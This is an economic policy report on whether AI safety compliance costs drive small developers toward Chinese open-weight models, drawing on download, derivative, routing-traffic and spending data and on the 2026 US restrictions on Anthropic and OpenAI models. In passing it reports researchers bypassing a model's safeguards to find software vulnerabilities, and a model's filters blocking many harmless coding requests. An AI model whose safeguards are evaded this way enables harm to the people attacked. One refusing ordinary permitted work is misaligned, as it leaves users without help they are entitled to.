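Environmental rules may also push production to countries with weaker rules, which economists call the pollution-haven problem. The evidence is mixed. Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, followed American multinationals from 1966 to 1999 and compared firms by how much stricter the Clean Air Act became for their plants. The tighter rules led affected firms to increase their foreign assets by 5.3 per cent and their foreign output by 9 per cent, but the firms did not favour developing countries,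 where rules would usually have been weakest. Naegele and Zaklan (2019) studied trade in manufactured goods under the EU's carbon market, which makes factories pay for emissions, and found no evidence that production had moved abroad. This may be partly because many factories received free permits.

California's cannabis market is a well-known case of buyers staying with an unregulated product. Licensed shops opened there in 2018 and must sell tested, tracked and taxed goods, while unlicensed sellers avoid all three. Several years later, state-commissioned estimates still put the licensed share of consumption at less than half. The effect of compliance costs alone is hard to isolate, because taxes on each sale also raise the price, many towns allow no licensed shops, and the unlicensed sellers were there first. Most of their customers stayed with them, much like a start-up that had chosen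 a Chinese model for its price before any AI rules existed.

### How closely does AI resemble these cases?

Whether business moved in these cases depended a good deal on whom the rule applied to. Bank capital rules apply to the lender, so a family can avoid them completely by borrowing from a shadow bank. The GDPR applies to anyone with European users, so an app developer could comply, leave the market or break the law, but could not escape the duty by switching suppliers.

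| Rule | Who must comply | Can a buyer avoid the rule by changing supplier? | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank rules | The bank | Yes, by borrowing from a shadow bank | Shadow banks gained share |
| US air-pollution rules | The factory | Yes, by buying imports | Some production went abroad |
| California cannabis rules | The seller | Yes, illegally | Many buyers stayed with unlicensed sellers |
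| GDPR, apps | Any developer with EU users | No | Apps left and fewer arrived |
| GDPR, websites | The website and its vendors | Partly, by using fewer vendors | Sites dropped small vendors, then largely returned |
| French duties at 50 employees | The employer | No | Some firms stayed small, others under-reported |
| EU high-risk AI duties | Mostly the seller of the product | No | Not yet in force |
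| EU and US duties on AI models | The model's maker | In principle, if a foreign maker ignores the rule | Not measured |

A start-up selling a hiring tool in Europe is in much the same position as the app developers. Its duties under the high-risk rules barely depend on which model it uses, so it is more likely to withdraw the product or never launch it than to switch models.

Duties on model makers look more like the bank rules, because customers can avoid the cost by using a foreign maker that ignores the duties. But shadow banks were lawfully outside the banks' rules, whereas the AI Act covers a Chinese maker that offers its model in the EU, at least on paper. The burden on model makers also seems much lighter than the burden on banks. By The Future Society's estimate, a closed-model maker could pass on the full cost and barely change its prices. A maker could still respond as the banks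 did and stop serving customers it considered too risky, which would push them elsewhere regardless of price.

The effect of a regulatory cost also depends on how similar the alternatives are. A mortgage is nearly the same whoever provides it, and online shadow banks relied almost entirely on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies that support the market for standard mortgages. The shadow banks' customers even paid 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points more in interest, apparently for a more convenient service. With substitutes that close, a modest regulatory cost can move a lot of business. A foreign open-weight model is a close substitute only for some tasks, and the same compliance cost would cause more firms to switch for those tasks.

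The older cases may understate the danger in one respect. Moving a factory takes years, which probably limits how much production any pollution rule can drive abroad, but changing a software supplier can take an afternoon. The websites made three quarters of their cut in vendors within two days of the GDPR deadline.

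## How widely do small developers use foreign open-weight models?

Nobody keeps a register of which AI model each start-up uses, and the maker of a downloaded model doesn't know who runs it. Researchers therefore rely on indirect measures such as downloads, modified models that people publish, traffic through middlemen and company spending. Chinese models lead in downloads, in modified models and, since spring 2026, in traffic on one large marketplace, but they account for very little company spending. Almost none of these measures distinguish small firms from large companies or students.

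### Downloads from Hugging Face

The most quoted figure comes from *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at MIT and Hugging Face. Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face and American developers for 15.8 per cent, as Meinhardt and colleagues report. The two shares add up to only a third because many downloads are of models from individuals and groups with no clear home country. Hugging Face (2026) puts their share at about half of all downloads over four years. If a hobbyist compresses a model from Alibaba's Qwen family and publishes the smaller copy, downloads of the copy may be counted in this group although the original is Chinese.

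In March 2026 Hugging Face put the share for Chinese models over the past year at 41 per cent, more than for any other country. It didn't explain how it had assigned models to countries, so part of the jump from 17 per cent may come from a change of method.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) uses a narrower count with clearer rules. It tracks about 1,500 prominent language models and sorts them by where the developer has its headquarters. From November 2023 to March 2026, people downloaded Chinese models 1.15 billion times, American ones 723 million times and European ones 163 million times, which gives Chinese models a 56 per cent share. Subtracting the totals from a year earlier gives a Chinese share of 62 per cent for the latest twelve months. Lambert and Brand removed suspicious spikes from the data up to July 2025 but not from later data, so their figures probably exaggerate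 how fast downloads grew.

A download here means any request for a model's files. Many software teams have automated tests that download a model again whenever a programmer changes the code. A team that runs these tests 20 times each working day makes about 5,000 downloads a year, even if it has no customers. A bank that downloads a model once and copies it to a thousand machines makes only one download. A start-up that rents an open-weight model from a host usually makes none, because the host keeps its own copy.

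Automatic fetching mostly inflates download counts for small models. In February 2026 six small Qwen models had about as many downloads as everything from six other developers combined, including OpenAI and Mistral. Models with under a billion parameters have received 83 per cent of downloads of models whose size is known, and those with over 100 billion have received 1 per cent, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese news summary of a Hugging Face report. Models with under a billion parameters can tag documents or improve search, but they can't replace a leading closed model in a coding assistant. A start-up that leaves a closed model usually needs something much larger.

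Among large models, the Chinese share of downloads depends on size. Lambert and Brand list the ten most downloaded models in each size class as of May 2026. Their figures add up to a Chinese share of a quarter for models of 100 to 250 billion parameters, where OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b alone had nearly half of the downloads. Above 250 billion parameters, the Chinese share was about four fifths, and the only other models in the top ten were two versions of Meta's Llama. So a small developer has a popular American option in the smaller of these classes, but one that wants a larger open-weight model will probably use a Chinese one.

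Company and government totals are much higher and harder to check. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports that Alibaba told Bloomberg its models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months. That is 500 million a month, over three times what Lambert and Brand counted for Qwen in February. The headline's comparison may not be like for like, because the figures for Google (418 million) and Meta (227 million) come from Hugging Face, while Alibaba may have included other download sites. China's industry ministry claims more than 10 billion downloads for all Chinese open models, according to *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026) in the state-run Global Times.

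### Models built on other models

People who fine-tune a model can publish the result on Hugging Face and name the original. These derivatives are better evidence than downloads that someone worked with the model. Chinese models were the base of 63 per cent of new derivatives in September 2025. Lambert and Brand put the share at 70 per cent by February 2026, nearly all of it Qwen.

Counts of models derived from Qwen vary with the definition. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 in March 2026, or over 200,000 including every model tagged Qwen. Its autumn report, Reynolds (2026), *State of Open Source on Hugging Face*, published on 30 November, put the number at more than 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). Alibaba claims over 300,000.

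Most of these models have hardly any users. By July 2026, 85.6 per cent of all models on Hugging Face had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5 per cent of models accounted for 99.2 per cent of downloads. Lambert and Brand include a derivative once it has more than five downloads, a threshold that a student and a few classmates could reach. Large companies also add to the count. Nvidia and AMD each published more than 200 models in the first seven months of 2026, many of them versions of existing models tuned for their own chips. The worldwide share also includes derivatives by Chinese developers, for whom Qwen isn't a foreign model.

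The bigger problem for the claim about compliance costs is that nobody can publish a derivative of a closed model, so a start-up that leaves Anthropic for Qwen looks the same in these data as one that leaves Llama for Qwen. The rising Chinese share can therefore show developers moving from American open-weight models to Chinese ones, but not developers leaving closed models.

### South Korea, where firms and developers disagree

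The best national data come from a study by Choi Seong-jin, a business professor at Hanyang University, which the think tank Rockbridge Network Korea published on 16 October 2026. According to ZDNet Korea's *국내 AI 파생 모델 절반이 중국산* (2026), Choi examined 7,939 derivative language models from 1,993 Korean accounts on Hugging Face. The share of new releases built on Chinese models was 1.2 per cent in 2023, 7.2 per cent in 2024 and 22.0 per cent in 2025. In the first eight months of 2026 it reached 49.3 per cent of 1,845 models, against 35.9 per cent for American models and 14.9 per cent for Korean ones. Qwen accounted for 864 of the models, and DeepSeek, which is far better known in Korea, for 19.

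The jump in 2026 came as South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January, but the Chinese share worldwide had already passed 60 per cent the previous autumn. Over the same period in Korea, the American share fell from 79.5 per cent, so the change was probably in large part a switch from Llama and other American open-weight models to Qwen.

Choi also looked at companies and found almost the opposite. None of the 102 small and mid-sized firms in the study's survey said they were using Chinese AI services, according to *韩智库报告：今年1至8月，韩国近半新AI模型基于中国基模* (李 and 唐, 2026). The public code of 36 large Korean companies didn't mention Chinese models either, while 14 of 57 individual developers had them in their code.

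If the 102 firms were a random sample and answered accurately, finding no users among them would suggest that the true share is below about 3 per cent. Neither condition can be assumed. A manager may not know which model is inside a product the firm bought or built, or may not count a downloaded model as a "service", and a firm worried about its customers' reaction has a reason not to disclose its use. Public code also misses a lot of use. Moon (2026) reports in *Chinese AI powers half of Korea's new models* that the Korean government dropped Naver Cloud, one of the country's biggest technology companies, from its programme for home-grown models because Naver had used components from Qwen. An official at a Korean AI start-up also told Moon that the company mainly used Qwen and DeepSeek for its busiest services.

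Shaoshan Liu, the former head of PerceptIn, a company whose compliance costs are often cited in the American debate, was among those who warned against reading the 49.3 per cent as a measure of business use. He told the Global Times that the Hugging Face data reflect what developers choose to work with, while the survey reflects formal purchasing, deployment and compliance. In *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models*, Lee (2026) quotes an industry official who described much of the Qwen use as "lightweight experiments and day-to-day development work". Lee's headline goes further than the study by referring to "AI services", since a published derivative need not be part of any service.

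### Traffic on routing services

OpenRouter sells access to many companies' models through one account, so it can compare closed and open-weight models directly. It measures use in tokens.

Lambert and Brand found that, among the ten most used open models on OpenRouter each month, Chinese models' share of tokens rose from 2.8 per cent to 72.7 per cent in the 14 months to January 2026. That month, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI together had 55 per cent of all OpenRouter usage, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*. Chinese open-weight models therefore probably had at most about a third of total traffic.

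By June the three American companies were down to 33 per cent. In July the six most popular models were all Chinese, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was seventh, according to 龙 in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. By the week ending 11 October, Chinese models had been ahead of American ones for 24 weeks in a row, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Gain Ground Overseas as Open Source Challenges US Rivals*. The run therefore began in early May, before the US government restricted access to Anthropic's models in June, although the restriction may have added to the lead.

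OpenRouter's customers are an unusual group. Companies that have contracts with Anthropic or a large cloud provider send their requests there directly, and none of that traffic appears on OpenRouter. People who want to compare prices and switch quickly have the most reason to use it. Shares can also change fast. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, and by January it had 27.2 per cent of the open-model tokens. Token counts also don't show how many customers use a model, since one firm running coding agents all night can use more tokens than thousands of people asking short questions.

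In June 2026 open models, including American and European ones, handled almost a third of the AI requests on Vercel, a platform that hosts websites and apps. If Chinese models had the same 73 per cent share of open-model use there as on OpenRouter in January, they would have handled roughly 24 per cent of Vercel's requests. This is only a rough guess, because the two platforms have different customers and Vercel's figure counts requests while OpenRouter's counts tokens.

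### What companies spend

Spending data suggest a much less dramatic shift. Ramp, an American company that handles businesses' expenses, can see what its customers pay AI suppliers. Its lead economist, Ara Kharazian, told Kulp in August 2026 that spending on open-weight models was growing at a "marginal but meaningful" rate, though he gave no percentage. He said that spending spiked when a new Chinese model attracted attention, and that Chinese developers weren't yet much of a threat to the leading American ones.

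Firms can use a model heavily while spending little on it. Suppose a group of firms sends half its tokens to a closed model and half to a Chinese one that costs a tenth as much. The Chinese model then has 50 per cent of the traffic but 9 per cent of the spending. If the firms run the Chinese model themselves, they pay for cloud computing or hardware rather than for the model. Some money goes to companies that host the models. Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs open-weight models, including Chinese ones, for large customers, has passed $1 billion in annualised revenue, the investor Cynthia Zhang told Yicai Global.

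Large companies mostly seem to be testing open-weight models. Scott Likens, chief AI engineer at the consultancy PwC, told Kulp that the models came up constantly with clients but that he didn't see them in use "at scale". The software firm Smartsheet mainly uses models from Anthropic and Amazon and is exploring a few open ones. Hugging Face reports that over 30 per cent of the Fortune 500 have verified accounts on its site, but a company can have an account without using a Chinese model, or any model at all.

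Some well-funded start-ups have gone further. Zhang says that Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, and Genspark, which sells AI agents, are developing their own models from Chinese ones. Cursor, a popular coding tool, fine-tuned its Composer model from a large Chinese model, and Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* gives this as an example of a wider pattern. Hugging Face download counts don't include the programmers who use Composer.

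### Where the 80 per cent comes from

A common claim is that 80 per cent of American AI start-ups use Chinese open-weight models. An article from CEPA, a Washington think tank, says "as many as" 80 per cent and attributes the figure to "Silicon Valley venture capitalists". The figure seems to come from Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. In August 2025 The Economist reported his view that when a start-up pitched investors a product built on open models, there was about an 80 per cent chance that the model was Chinese.

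The 80 per cent figure covers only start-ups that already use open models. To get a share of all start-ups, one has to multiply it by the share that use open models. The result is 16 per cent if 20 per cent of start-ups use them, 24 per cent if 30 per cent do, and 40 per cent if half do. The popular version, which applies the figure to all start-ups, could be true only if every start-up used an open model.

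Casado's estimate was also an impression from meetings, and start-ups that pitch to a large technology investor aren't typical small firms. It is consistent, though, with Chinese models' share of open-model derivatives and traffic, which is about 70 per cent. But a firm that "uses" a Chinese model may use it for only one task. Most firms now buy from several suppliers, so a start-up may send its simplest work to Qwen and everything difficult to Claude, and count as a user of both.

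Nearly 200 American start-ups signed a letter asking the Trump administration not to ban Chinese models, which shows that a number of start-ups use them. The letter can't be used to work out a percentage, because some firms may have signed on principle and nobody knows how many others use the models.

### What can be said about small developers

| Measure | Latest value | Date | Whom it covers | Main bias |
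|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face downloads, all models | 41% Chinese | Year to March 2026 | Anyone who fetches a model | Automatic fetching, unclear method |
| Downloads of about 1,500 language models | 56% Chinese since 2023 | March 2026 | Anyone who fetches one of them | Small models dominate |
| New derivatives worldwide | 70% with a Chinese base | February 2026 | People who publish modified models | Many have no users, closed models can't appear |
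| New derivatives in South Korea | 49.3% with a Chinese base | January to August 2026 | Korean accounts on Hugging Face | Same as above |
| Korean company survey | 0 of 102 use Chinese AI services | Published October 2026 | Small and mid-sized firms | Firms may not know or may not say |
| OpenRouter tokens | Chinese models ahead of American ones for 24 weeks | 11 October 2026 | Customers of one marketplace | Price-sensitive and heavy users |
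| Vercel requests | Nearly a third to open models of any origin | June 2026 | Developers of websites and apps | Not only Chinese models |
| Ramp spending | "Marginal but meaningful" growth | August 2026 | Ramp's business customers | Misses free downloads, understates cheap models |
| Casado's estimate | 80% of start-ups that use open models | August 2025 | Start-ups seeking investment | One investor's impression |

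Only the Korean survey was designed to describe small and mid-sized firms, and it found no users. The other evidence about start-ups covers companies whose main product is AI, many of them American and well funded. Given the Casado arithmetic and the Vercel and OpenRouter figures, it seems plausible that roughly a sixth to a third of those companies use a Chinese model for at least part of their work in 2026. The share could well be higher by December, because traffic shifted quickly during the year. It is probably much lower among ordinary small firms that add a chatbot or a sorting tool to an existing business, and many of them wouldn't know which model they were using.

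There is fairly good evidence for the fourth link in the claim, that firms which switch choose foreign open-weight models over domestic ones. Developers who choose open weights mostly choose Chinese models, though many still use gpt-oss, Gemma and Llama.

These shares also put a rough upper limit on how many firms have moved because of compliance costs, since those firms can't outnumber the firms that use Chinese models for any reason. In the earlier hypothetical example, a rule did net harm once more than 25 per cent of products moved. If 24 per cent of American AI start-ups used Chinese models, and all of them had left safeguarded models because of compliance costs, the rule would still do slightly more good than harm. If a third of start-ups had moved for that reason, it would do net harm.

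## Do small developers switch because of compliance costs, price or lost access?

The share of start-ups that switched because of compliance costs can be no larger than the share that use Chinese models. How much smaller it is depends on why those firms chose Chinese models. Researchers can ask the firms, and can also check whether their answers fit when they switched and what kinds of firms switched.

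### The reasons firms give

Lindy.ai, which makes an AI assistant, is the clearest case of a company switching because of price. Its Anthropic bill was larger than its payroll, and its founder told NPR that moving to a model a tenth of the price had saved the company millions of dollars. AI safety rules are very unlikely to have played a part. Lindy builds on other companies' models, so California's SB 53 doesn't cover it, and managing email and calendars isn't a high-risk use under EU law.

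A price gap that wide outweighs compliance costs at quite low volumes. The 2021 study for the European Commission put the yearly compliance cost of one high-risk system at €29,277, excluding the quality management system. A firm that cuts its model bill by 90 per cent saves that much once the original bill passes about €32,500 a year, or €2,700 a month. Above that, the lower price saves more than eliminating all the system's paperwork would, and changing model seems to remove little of that paperwork. This calculation excludes any sales the firm loses because the cheaper model is worse.

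Lindy is only one firm, but nine people who run companies that buy AI models, or who help choose the technology, explain their thinking in four news articles by NPR, Kulp, Hürriyet Daily News and Sataua (*Businesses are experimenting with cheaper Chinese AI models*, 2026).

| Firm | What it does about models | Reason given | Article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindy.ai | Moved everything to DeepSeek | Price | NPR |
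| Airbnb | Relied on Alibaba's Qwen in 2025 | Quality, speed and price | NPR |
| Comment.io | Stays with Anthropic and OpenAI | Quality, and subsidised prices | NPR |
| DoorDash | Uses a model from Moonshot, a Chinese company | Quality and price | Sataua |
| SmartBear | Tests Chinese open-weight models | Price, speed, fear that a lab becomes a competitor | Kulp |
| Smartsheet | Mostly uses American models, explores open ones | A hedge against price swings | Kulp |
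| Tanium | Tests an American open-weight model | Performance close to closed models on some tasks | Kulp |
| Stems Labs | Sees open models as an alternative | Lost access to Anthropic's Fable 5 | Hürriyet Daily News |
| Barndoor AI | Wants to stay flexible | Models can suddenly become unavailable | Hürriyet Daily News |

Six of the nine mention price, two mention access, and none mentions the cost of complying with AI safety rules. Harman Kaur, Tanium's chief technology officer, comes closest, but her concerns weigh against switching. She told Kulp that the company was still working out what governance an open-weight model would need, and that she didn't know whether it should offer its customers a Chinese one.

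The count of nine may be unreliable. Kulp was writing about AI bills and Hürriyet Daily News about the American access restrictions, so each was likely to find people complaining about that topic. A founder also has little reason to tell a reporter that the firm changed models to get around a safety rule. At most four of the firms are small, and most operate in the United States, where small developers have few AI safety duties to avoid.

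The surveys about compliance have a different gap, because answers about giving up AI don't show which model a firm picks if it keeps using AI. The one European company that connected compliance with model choice, a legal-technology firm described by Hacker and colleagues, found compliance harder with open models.

### Which firms move first

Price should push the heaviest users to switch first, while compliance costs should push the smallest firms first. Iz Beltagy, a research director at the Allen Institute for AI, told Kulp that, apart from regulated industries, the businesses most interested in open models have finished prototyping and have enough traffic to care what each request costs. SmartBear, a software company, fits that description. It gave little thought to cost for a year and a half, and began testing open-weight models once it had found products it expected to sell for years.

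Comment.io, by contrast, was only weeks old when its co-founder Jon Gordner spoke to NPR. He would rather pay for American models than spend two or three weeks fixing a cheaper model's mistakes. He expects to look at Chinese models when Anthropic and OpenAI stop selling subscriptions at a steep discount. A heavy user switching while a young firm stays is what one would expect if price were the cause. But Comment.io makes a writing tool for programmers and has hardly any compliance costs, so its choice doesn't predict what a seven-person firm selling a hiring tool would do.

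Large companies also feel pressure from the cost of AI. Uber's chief executive said the company had used up a year's AI budget in one quarter, though Uber didn't tell NPR whether it uses Chinese models. A legal review or a quality management system would be a very small expense for a company that size.

Firms also tend to mix models, which is hard to explain by fixed costs. Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Sataua that a company might well use an open-source model for one task and Claude for another. Mixing makes sense as a way to reduce the bill, but it wouldn't avoid a fixed cost attached to the closed model, because the firm would still owe the full amount if it used that model for any task.

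Price alone does not explain why firms switch to a foreign model. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) lists its strongest model, Sol, at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, and its cheapest, Luna, at $1 and $6. The Chinese company Z.ai charges $0.15 and $0.50 for GLM-5.3-Flash, according to Fortune (2026). A start-up that processes a billion input tokens and 200 million output tokens a month would pay $11,000 with Sol, $2,200 with Luna and $250 with the Chinese model. It could get about four fifths of the possible saving by moving from Sol to Luna, without leaving OpenAI. A firm that goes on to the Chinese model does so to save the remaining $1,950 a month, or because it finds that model better than Luna.

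Model quality also matters, and it changes in jumps. Tunguz (2026) finds in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* that the use of open models on OpenRouter surges when a new one comes out and then settles at a higher level. Tunguz is an investor, but Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian sees similar spikes in company spending. Anyone who finds a jump in the use of Chinese models just after a new law therefore has to check what DeepSeek or Alibaba released that month.

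### Regulation that favours self-hosting

Data regulation does push some firms towards open-weight models. The other group of interested businesses Beltagy describes is in finance and healthcare, where keeping data on the firm's own machines matters. Atalan similarly says that companies outside the United States may not want to send their records to an American supplier. A hospital that uses a closed model has to agree with its maker on how patients' notes are handled, which it can avoid by running a downloaded model itself.

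The hospital's fixed compliance cost in the earlier formula is higher with model A, the closed one, because of privacy rules, so abolishing every AI safety rule would not make the hospital switch back.

Self-hosting also has a fixed cost. Atalan mentions $30,000 for a suitable computer, which is close to the yearly compliance cost of one high-risk system in the 2021 study. A firm then has to choose a model, test it and check the download for malicious code. A company with a technical department can manage this, but a small developer trying to save on fixed costs would do better to rent an open-weight model from a host. It would then give up the control over data that makes self-hosting attractive.

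Snehal Antani, who runs the security firm Horizon3.ai, warned in a statement to Sataua that start-ups using cheap Chinese models may expose their code and customers' data to foreign surveillance. That risk comes mainly from using a Chinese company's own service. Antani is also concerned about flaws in the models, which remain even if a firm runs the weights itself.

Safeguards can also drive customers away. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it required 30 days' storage of customer data so that it could study attempts to bypass the model's protections. Anthropic admitted that the policy "carries real costs for us with customers". A bank that may not store its records on another company's servers has a good reason to choose a different model. Fable 5's filters also blocked many harmless requests, and the company later made them stricter, which caused more false alarms in routine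 coding. Both problems can make a closed model less attractive to customers of any size, and both are separate from the paperwork of compliance. Nobody has published how many customers left because of them.

### The American access restrictions of 2026

Developers can also leave a closed model because they have lost access to it or fear they will. The most important case began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

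On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for the most capable models. Under the framework, a developer could let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing of model releases. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part, and that the order didn't define which models it covered.

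A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while only selected partners working on cyber defence could use Mythos 5. On 12 June, Anthropic received an order to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Its other models stayed on sale.

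The government acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic was defending its product, but if its tests are right, the order kept foreign customers from a capability they could get from a Chinese competitor.

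Restrictions then spread to OpenAI and eased within weeks:

- On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. The same day OpenAI released GPT-5.6, at the government's request, only as a preview for around 20 approved companies, as Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports. OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.
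- On 30 June the government lifted the controls on Fable 5, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July, 19 days after withdrawing it.
- On 8 July the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for general release. OpenAI opened it to ordinary users the next day, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 models are here* (2026).

The government kept a say over the most sensitive uses. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, cites CNBC's finding that Anthropic and OpenAI needed official approval for the partners in their restricted cyber programmes. The White House called participation voluntary. In early August it reportedly finished the framework that the June order had called for, but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the threat of another order makes the scheme compulsory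 in practice. The centre is left-leaning and critical of the administration, but it accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), by the same writer, notes that the text was still secret on 13 October.

Small developers had regained ordinary access to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 well before the end of 2026, but they could not tell from the last public account of the framework what could trigger another withdrawal.

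The June order restricted access rather than imposing a fixed compliance cost. Because it bound Anthropic, no start-up could have paid to keep Fable 5, and an exemption for small firms would not have helped. An access rule could later create compliance costs, however. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's briefing, says that developers and their customers need to consider internal controls on the nationality of users. Like the identity check in the earlier example, checking each user would cost more as a firm grew, and the cost would fall only on products built on the restricted closed model.

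Fable 5 had also been on sale for only three days. Few firms could have built a product around it in that time, and Anthropic's customers could still use its older models. The order probably did more to damage trust than to force anyone to move. Oren Michels, the head of Barndoor AI, told Hürriyet Daily News that relying on one leading model makes a product much less reliable. Haitham Mengad of Stems Labs called the episode a "powerful moment" that made open source look like an alternative. Neither is reported to have switched.

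### How much of the shift came before the order

Hürriyet Daily News reports the restrictions alongside the decline in Google, Anthropic and OpenAI's share on OpenRouter between January and June 2026. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026), which analyzes weekly data by company, covers some of the dates in between.

| Period | Combined share of the three firms | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Four weeks from April 2025 | 73.1% | Codesota |
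| January 2026 | 55% | Hürriyet Daily News |
| Four weeks to 14 April 2026 | 35.4% | Codesota |
| June 2026 | 33% | Hürriyet Daily News |

Nearly nine tenths of the fall from January to June, 19.6 of 22 points, had happened by mid-April, two months before the order. The other 2.4 points were lost from mid-April into June, and for eight weeks of that period Fable 5 was either unreleased or freely available.

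The two sources may calculate shares differently. If Codesota's method gave figures five points lower than the newspaper's, the April share would be about 40 per cent on the newspaper's scale. Roughly two thirds of the fall would still have come before mid-April, so the order can't have caused much of it.

Chinese models' share of the tokens American companies use on OpenRouter also began rising well before June. Park, writing for the news site Forkast, cites CNBC data that put the share at 4.5 per cent in the first half of 2025 and at least 30 per cent in every week since 8 February 2026. An OpenRouter employee quoted in The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* said Chinese open models were 60 to 90 per cent cheaper.

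CNBC's series had peaked at 46 per cent when it was published on 7 July, and an August article in Fortune (2026) reports that the share reached a record 58 per cent by mid-July. This 12-point rise in the weeks after the order suggests an access effect, but the published figures are too inconsistent to date a jump. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* gives a figure of 63 per cent for the first week of July. Z.ai also released GLM-5.2, a strong open model, at around the time of the restrictions, which may explain some of any rise.

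By mid-July Fable 5 was back and anyone could use GPT-5.6. If lost access had been the main cause, some of the traffic should have returned, but Chinese models stayed ahead into the autumn. Lasting distrust could explain that, but so could low prices. According to OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026), its traffic figures also leave out use of the makers' own services, where many of Fable 5's customers would have been.

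### Does switching follow the rules?

If compliance costs drove the switching, it should be more common where rules are stricter, speed up when the rules take effect or shortly before, and cluster among firms the rules only just cover.

Compliance costs can explain very little of the switch among American start-ups, at least so far. American firms on OpenRouter moved to Chinese models very quickly, even though small developers in the United States have few AI safety duties. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, a month before the Chinese share passed 30 per cent, but it doesn't cover small developers, and Colorado's rules had not yet taken effect.

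South Korea offers only weak evidence that compliance costs make developers switch. The share of new Korean models built on Chinese ones more than doubled in the year the AI Basic Act took effect, but it had tripled the year before, when no such law was in force. Fines were also put off for at least a year, so ignoring the law cost little. Much of the change was probably a move away from American open-weight models, and the Act gives developers no reason to make that move.

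The EU has the strictest rules for small developers but the least evidence on whether compliance costs make them switch, because its most expensive duties have not begun. In late July 2026 it postponed the duties for high-risk systems. If preparing for those duties had been pushing sellers of hiring and credit software towards Chinese models, those firms should have switched less after the delay, while firms selling unregulated products kept switching at the same rate. Someone with billing records for European start-ups could check this now, but the result would be less clear because the Commission had proposed the delay the previous November and some firms probably stopped preparing then.

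Nobody can yet compare firms just inside and just outside the scope of a costly rule. In the EU that will mean comparing firms of the same size that sell different products, such as software that ranks job applicants and software that drafts letters.

### A study that could separate the causes

The high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027, so researchers have a year to collect a baseline. They would need three groups of small firms: European sellers of high-risk products, European sellers of similar products outside the high-risk list, and American sellers of the same high-risk products. Each month they should use invoices and server logs, not managers' answers, to record which models handled each firm's requests and what the firm paid for them.

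Suppose the share using a foreign open-weight model rises from 20 to 32 per cent among European sellers of high-risk products, and from 20 to 28 per cent in the other two groups. Cheaper models would explain the eight-point rise common to all three groups, and the rule could account for at most the other four points. An American access restriction would affect both European groups alike, so it would not distort the comparison between them. The researchers would have to check that the firms had switched from closed models, because a firm moving from Llama to Qwen was already using an open-weight model. They would also have to treat new products separately from those already on the market, which the duties may not cover.

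A simple comparison needs about 1,100 firms in each of two groups to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between 20 and 25 per cent. Detecting a difference between 20 and 30 per cent takes 290 firms in each group. The Korean survey that found no users of Chinese AI services covered 102 firms.

That design would show whether the rule made firms switch, but not whether paperwork was the reason, since a firm might instead want to hide from the regulator. To test this, if more small firms apply to a regulator's test programme than it can take, the authorities could draw lots for free help with the documents and the quality management system, then track both groups for two years. If the firms that lost the draw moved to foreign open-weight models more often than the winners, the difference would directly measure how much the paperwork led firms to switch.

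## Do developers in poorer countries face the same pressure?

Most developing countries have no AI law that imposes compliance costs. A €30,000 bill would be harder to pay in Lagos than in Lyon, but firms in most poorer countries have no such domestic cost to avoid by switching to unvetted open-weight models. Among the countries in the table, Vietnam is the clearest exception.

| Country | Latest known status | Duties on small developers |
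|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | AI law in force since 1 March 2026 | Yes, with no exemption by size from the main duties |
| Peru | Rules approved in September 2025, phased in by sector | Yes, as each sector's date arrives |
| Brazil | Bill 2338 passed the Senate in 2024 and was stuck in the lower house in November 2026 | None from the bill yet |
| India | Voluntary guidelines, with a consultation on a law delayed in December 2026 | Only for online platforms, on synthetic media |
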